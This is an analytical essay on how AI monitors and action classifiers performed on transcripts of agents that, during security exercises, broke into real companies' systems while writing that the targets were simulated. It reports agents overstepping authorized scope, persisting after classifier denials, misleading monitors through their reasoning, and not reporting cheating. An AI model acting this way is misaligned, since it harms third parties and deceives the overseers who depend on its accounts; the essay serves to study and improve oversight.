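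A monitor that couldn't see the reasoning would have caught the Mythos 5 incident but missed the research model's. Neither showing nor hiding the reasoning works best in every case, and a developer can't know in advance which kind of case will come up.

The successful detection of the research model also came late. The model attacked neighbouring systems between actions 772 and 1028 and got into one of them, but recognised a real company only at action 1238. Even a monitor that read each line as the model wrote it would have had little evidence for more than 200 actions after the break-in. If the run had ended at action 1200, the monitor would probably have missed the attack.

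Opus 4.7 wrote that the company's website was real and that it had found real users, which should have made a monitor more likely to flag its actions, but it also wrote that the company was part of the exercise. The monitor still flagged half of the actions, so that excuse evidently had much less effect on it than Mythos 5's did. Without a result for the same transcript with the reasoning removed, it isn't clear whether the reasoning helped or hindered the monitor.

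Some of the failure on Mythos 5 may come from the model Anthropic used as the monitor. Anthropic separately gave nine models the incident transcripts up to just before the critical step and asked whether the systems involved were real. On the Mythos 5 and research-model transcripts, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 were the least likely to say yes, doing so roughly 0% to 22% of the time. Mythos 5.1 said yes about 65% and 79% of the time, respectively. These results may not carry over to monitoring, because the models answered as if the transcript were their own, whereas a monitor judges it from outside. Repeating the monitoring test with Mythos 5.1 as the monitor would be an easy way to check.

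### Judging each action before it runs

An offline monitor can't prevent an action because it reviews the action only after it has run. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each proposed action before it runs, unless an explicit rule allows that action. If the classifier denies the action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, Claude Code asks the user whether to approve the action.

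Anthropic calculated how many actions in each transcript this classifier would have denied. Anthropic doesn't say whether the classifier reads the agent's reasoning, so the results aren't directly comparable to the offline monitor's.

| Incident | Actions denied | What the model did after a denial, in a limited number of reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried similar actions, and the classifier blocked it again |
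| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the company and only gathered more information |
| Research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

If each action had the same independent chance of denial, three denials in a row would take about 7 actions on average at a 66% denial rate, about 11 at 55%, and more than 3,000 at 7%. The research model's whole run had only about 1,330 actions. Real denials cluster, because an agent that gets blocked often tries something similar next, so the true numbers would differ. Still, a user would almost certainly have heard about the first two attacks early on, and might never have heard about the third.

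Anthropic thinks the research model's rate was low because the run looked unusually like a normal exercise and the classifier is instructed not to block intended exercise activity. That exception is reasonable, since a classifier that stopped every simulated attack would make the exercises impossible. But it requires the classifier to decide whether a target belongs to the exercise. The research model got this wrong, and the classifier could make the same mistake from the same evidence.

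Mythos 5's persistence is less worrying than it sounds, because Anthropic saw it make only fairly simple changes after a denial and saw no sophisticated attempt to defeat the classifier. However, the company did too few reruns to estimate how often the model would eventually get past the classifier.

Anthropic's separate security classifiers, which stop people from using Claude to attack computer systems, did best, but their success is little evidence that they can detect rationalization. Three versions all triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, while reading the instructions, because these describe an offensive security exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each classifier still flagged more than 40% of turns in every transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session.

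Many of those flags came before the models had reached the public internet, when they were doing what the organisers had asked. The classifiers reacted to the subject matter and would have stopped a model that respected every limit just as quickly. Anthropic doesn't run them or auto mode during security evaluations, because they would flag too much. The classifiers would also miss the invoice agent, whose work involves no hacking.

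Anthropic also reports that new monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox while an agent is running, reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. It gives no percentage, and it introduced the monitors after the incidents, so they would need testing on cases their designers hadn't seen. The company may have been referring to these monitors when it said, in a statement reported by The Indian Express, that its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI test immediately. If so, the claim is consistent with the offline monitor's failure, because the two systems check for different things.

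### What the detection rates leave out

None of these figures comes with a false-alarm rate, the share of harmless activity that a monitor flags by mistake, so even the basic results are hard to interpret. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions, so if the monitor flagged 1% of them, it raised about 19 flags. That would be enough to distinguish the incident if ordinary transcripts had none. Anthropic's conclusion that the monitor would probably have missed the incident makes sense only if 19 flags wouldn't stand out from the number in ordinary transcripts, or if the second stage would have discarded them.

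The monitor flagged 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it couldn't see the reasoning, but perhaps only because they involved hacking. In a normal exercise, the agent's statement that a server belongs to the exercise is true, and a monitor that can't see it may flag legitimate work. The research model's result is evidence against this explanation, because its transcript was also full of hacking and the monitor flagged nothing in it without the reasoning. Running the monitor on a few hundred ordinary exercises, with and without the reasoning, would show how often it flags legitimate work.

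Even a low false-alarm rate matters when serious incidents are rare. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. A monitor that caught all six but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for every real case. At 0.1%, the ratio would still be more than 20 to one. People who read that many false alarms may start to skim them and close a case because the agent's explanation sounds plausible.

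Anthropic's later search shows one way to handle these numbers. It scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

The first stage looked for facts that an agent's beliefs can't change. For example, a public address is public even if the agent calls it simulated. The second stage relied on the judgement of a language model reviewer, so a persuasive trace could in principle have got past it. The reviewer did flag the Mythos 5 incident, but Anthropic already knew about that incident when it designed the search. It is harder to say whether the reviewer would have recognised an unfamiliar excuse.

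Outsiders haven't replicated any of these results. The evidence is one transcript per incident, and Anthropic built the agents and the monitors, chose the instructions and reported the outcome. It deserves some credit for publishing a failure of its own monitor. The three transcripts show that reasoning can mislead a monitor in a serious case, but not how often this happens.

### The July report made a similar mistake

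People can also be persuaded by a trace. In its first report on the incidents, Anthropic repeatedly described what the models believed, mostly on the evidence of what they had written. For example, it said that "Claude believed the package registry it was using to be part of the simulation".

The July report gave reasons for doubt. It noted that a human participant would probably have realized from the steps Mythos 5 took to publish its package that this was no longer just an evaluation. It also said that the model had "convinced itself" that it was in a simulation. Anthropic still treated the belief as the explanation for the attacks.

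In September, Anthropic withdrew the claim and explained that it had rushed to disclose the incidents. It had started its review on 23 July, identified all three incidents the next day and published on 30 July.

Unlike the monitor, the investigators recognized the attacks as unauthorized access to real systems and reported them that way, but the trace misled them about why the models had attacked. A company that wrongly blames a configuration error will fix its network settings and may not look for a problem in how it trains its models.

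More careful reading alone would probably not have corrected the error, because the doubts came largely from experiments on the transcripts. These experiments take weeks, so a company that has to report an incident within days will usually have only the text. It can still describe that text accurately, as in "The model wrote that the registry was simulated," which has remained true since July.

Other AI agents that read the write-ups may also be persuaded. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that cheat on very difficult tasks and don't make this clear in their output. Agents that later work on the same project often don't report the cheating either. The post suggests this is both because the later agents are misaligned themselves and because motivated reasoning or misleading descriptions in the write-ups have convinced them. This is one researcher's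 experience, not a controlled study. If it is typical, an excuse can persist after the agent that wrote it has finished, much as Mythos 5's conclusions may have persisted in the summaries of its own transcript.

### Reading activations instead of text

A monitor that reads a model's activations doesn't have to rely on the model's account of its reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin provide one test of this idea with probes trained on multiple-choice questions that included hints. The hints were an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, or a label in the question's formatting that marked one option as correct.

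When a model picks the hinted option, either the hint changed its answer or the model would have chosen that option anyway. The probes had to distinguish the first case, which Mirtaheri and Belkin call motivated reasoning, from the second. To make the task harder, the researchers discarded traces in which words such as "expert" or "hint" would have revealed the hint's influence.

The text monitor in the comparison, GPT-5 nano, received the question, the hint, all the reasoning, the answer and an explanation of how the hint worked. Even so, the probes matched it when applied before the model had written anything and beat it when applied afterwards, clearly for the Qwen and Gemma models and by a smaller margin for Llama.

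The probes were far from perfect in a harder version of the early test, where they also had to distinguish motivated cases from those where the model would resist the hint. Their AUC was between 65% and 82%. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen motivated case above a randomly chosen case of another kind, so guessing would give 50%. Even at 82%, a probe would rank almost one in five such pairs incorrectly.

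The probe's accuracy also depended on when in the reasoning it was applied. In one example with the Qwen model, a probe identified the option the hint favoured with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing halfway through, then rose to 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin interpret this as the model returning to the hint as it approaches its answer. A probe applied only in the middle of a trace could miss the hint's influence.

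The hints also swayed models much more on commonsense questions than on algebra problems, where the models often kept their own answer. This fits the idea that rationalizing is easier when there is more room for interpretation, as there is when an agent's limit is vague rather than exact.

Such probes would be harder to use on agents. The researchers could delete the hint and ask again, but an agent's motive isn't a single sentence to delete. The closest equivalent for the research model would be to remove its need for a new target, for example by offering it an exit. That would change everything it did afterwards, leaving no matching pair of answers to compare.

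The early probe is the most attractive because it could stop a bad decision before the model defends it, but it relied on reading the activations before any reasoning existed. By action 500 of a long task, the agent's context is full of its own earlier reasoning, including any excuses. Only someone with access to a model's internals can run a probe, which rules out most companies that use Claude or GPT models through a subscription. Mirtaheri and Belkin call for tests beyond multiple-choice questions with explicit hints, and they don't yet know which features their probes rely on.

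The comparison may also overstate the probes' advantage. GPT-5 nano is a small model with no special training for the task, while each probe learned from thousands of labelled examples. A stronger text monitor might narrow the gap.

### Could routine monitoring have caught everything?

METR reports that in the 44 incidents it catalogued, none of the agents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from their transcripts and other logs. It concludes that "routine monitoring measures could catch all of them if applied". Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI are less confident and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring more difficult.

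METR inferred its claim from the surviving records rather than by running a monitor on them. This establishes that the evidence was there, but the Mythos 5 incident, which isn't in any of the sources METR lists for its catalogue, shows why that may not be enough. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in that run. The monitor read a transcript containing the whole attack and let about 99% of the actions pass.

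The catalogue can also only contain incidents that somebody noticed, so it would omit any in which the agent's excuse fooled every reader. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't report or didn't catch. Even among the 44 cases, five involved an agent taking active steps that could have fooled the user on closer review.

The words "if applied" still matter, because in several cases nobody was looking. The earliest incident Anthropic disclosed in July had happened in April, and the two affected organisations the company had reached by then hadn't noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 incident went unnoticed from January to August, partly because Anthropic's first search missed the set of transcripts containing it. OpenAI took three months to discover that its model had spent a stranger's test tokens. Once Anthropic started looking in July, it found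 the first three incidents within a day.

METR and AISI are therefore describing different failures. Basic monitoring would have revealed many incidents far sooner, and adding it is probably the more urgent improvement for most developers. But as developers monitor more agents, a growing share of the remaining incidents will be ones where a monitor read the transcript and accepted the agent's explanation.

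### Checks that don't rely on the agent's account

The simplest defence is to have the monitor judge each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and to investigate if it flags either version. On Anthropic's figures, this would have caught all three incidents. It would roughly double the cost of monitoring and could also raise more false alarms. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts, the two together would flag between 1% and 2%, depending on how much their mistakes overlapped.

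Comparing the two verdicts also helps the investigator decide what to check. If a monitor objects to the actions but withdraws the objection after reading the reasoning, the correct verdict depends on whether the agent's explanation is true. The investigator should check that explanation against the tool outputs instead of rereading the argument for it. Separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised most of the outputs from its own incident as real when they saw them one at a time. A monitor that judged the outputs this way would have had strong evidence against the simulation theory, even if it were no more capable than the agent.

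A second check compares the original request with a running list of the systems, accounts and files that the agent has touched. A monitor that sees only one step at a time can approve every step, as in the repair cascades. The list would show the total without the agent's descriptions. For Mythos 5, it would have included email providers, phone services, payment companies and a public software registry, all for a task about one fictional company. For the research model, it would have included about 9,000 scanned systems, which might have raised an alarm even though the individual actions didn't.

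This check needs a clear scope to compare the footprint with, and the prompts in Anthropic's incidents didn't define one. It would also flag legitimate work that spreads widely, such as renaming a function in 60 files, so it should trigger a question to the user more often than an automatic block.

The third check is whether the agent had permission. Whenever an agent uses a new credential or enters a new system, the monitor would have to identify an instruction from the user, the developer or the system's owner that allows it. The agent's own reasoning wouldn't count. There is some reason for optimism, because when researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had authorized its actions, it conceded every time that they weren't permitted.

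Putting the question to the agent is riskier than putting it to a separate monitor, because the agent may produce another excuse. Mythos 5 often became more certain when researchers challenged it. The question also has to apply to systems the agent considers simulated, or the agent could avoid it by declaring that no real owner exists. Asking it about every public web page would be tiresome, so it makes most sense for actions involving a login, someone else's key or a change to another party's data.

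Anthropic has announced improvements to its offline monitor and, in the meantime, is running an additional classifier on its internal use of Claude, with instructions aimed at incidents like these. It hasn't published detection rates for either. Specific instructions should help with known excuses, such as the claim that the internet is simulated. Mythos 5 gave a different excuse in the AISI test, where it accepted that the website was real but decided that the people weren't. A good test of any new monitor would therefore withhold one kind of excuse from the developers while they write the instructions, then measure how often the monitor catches it and how many harmless transcripts it flags.
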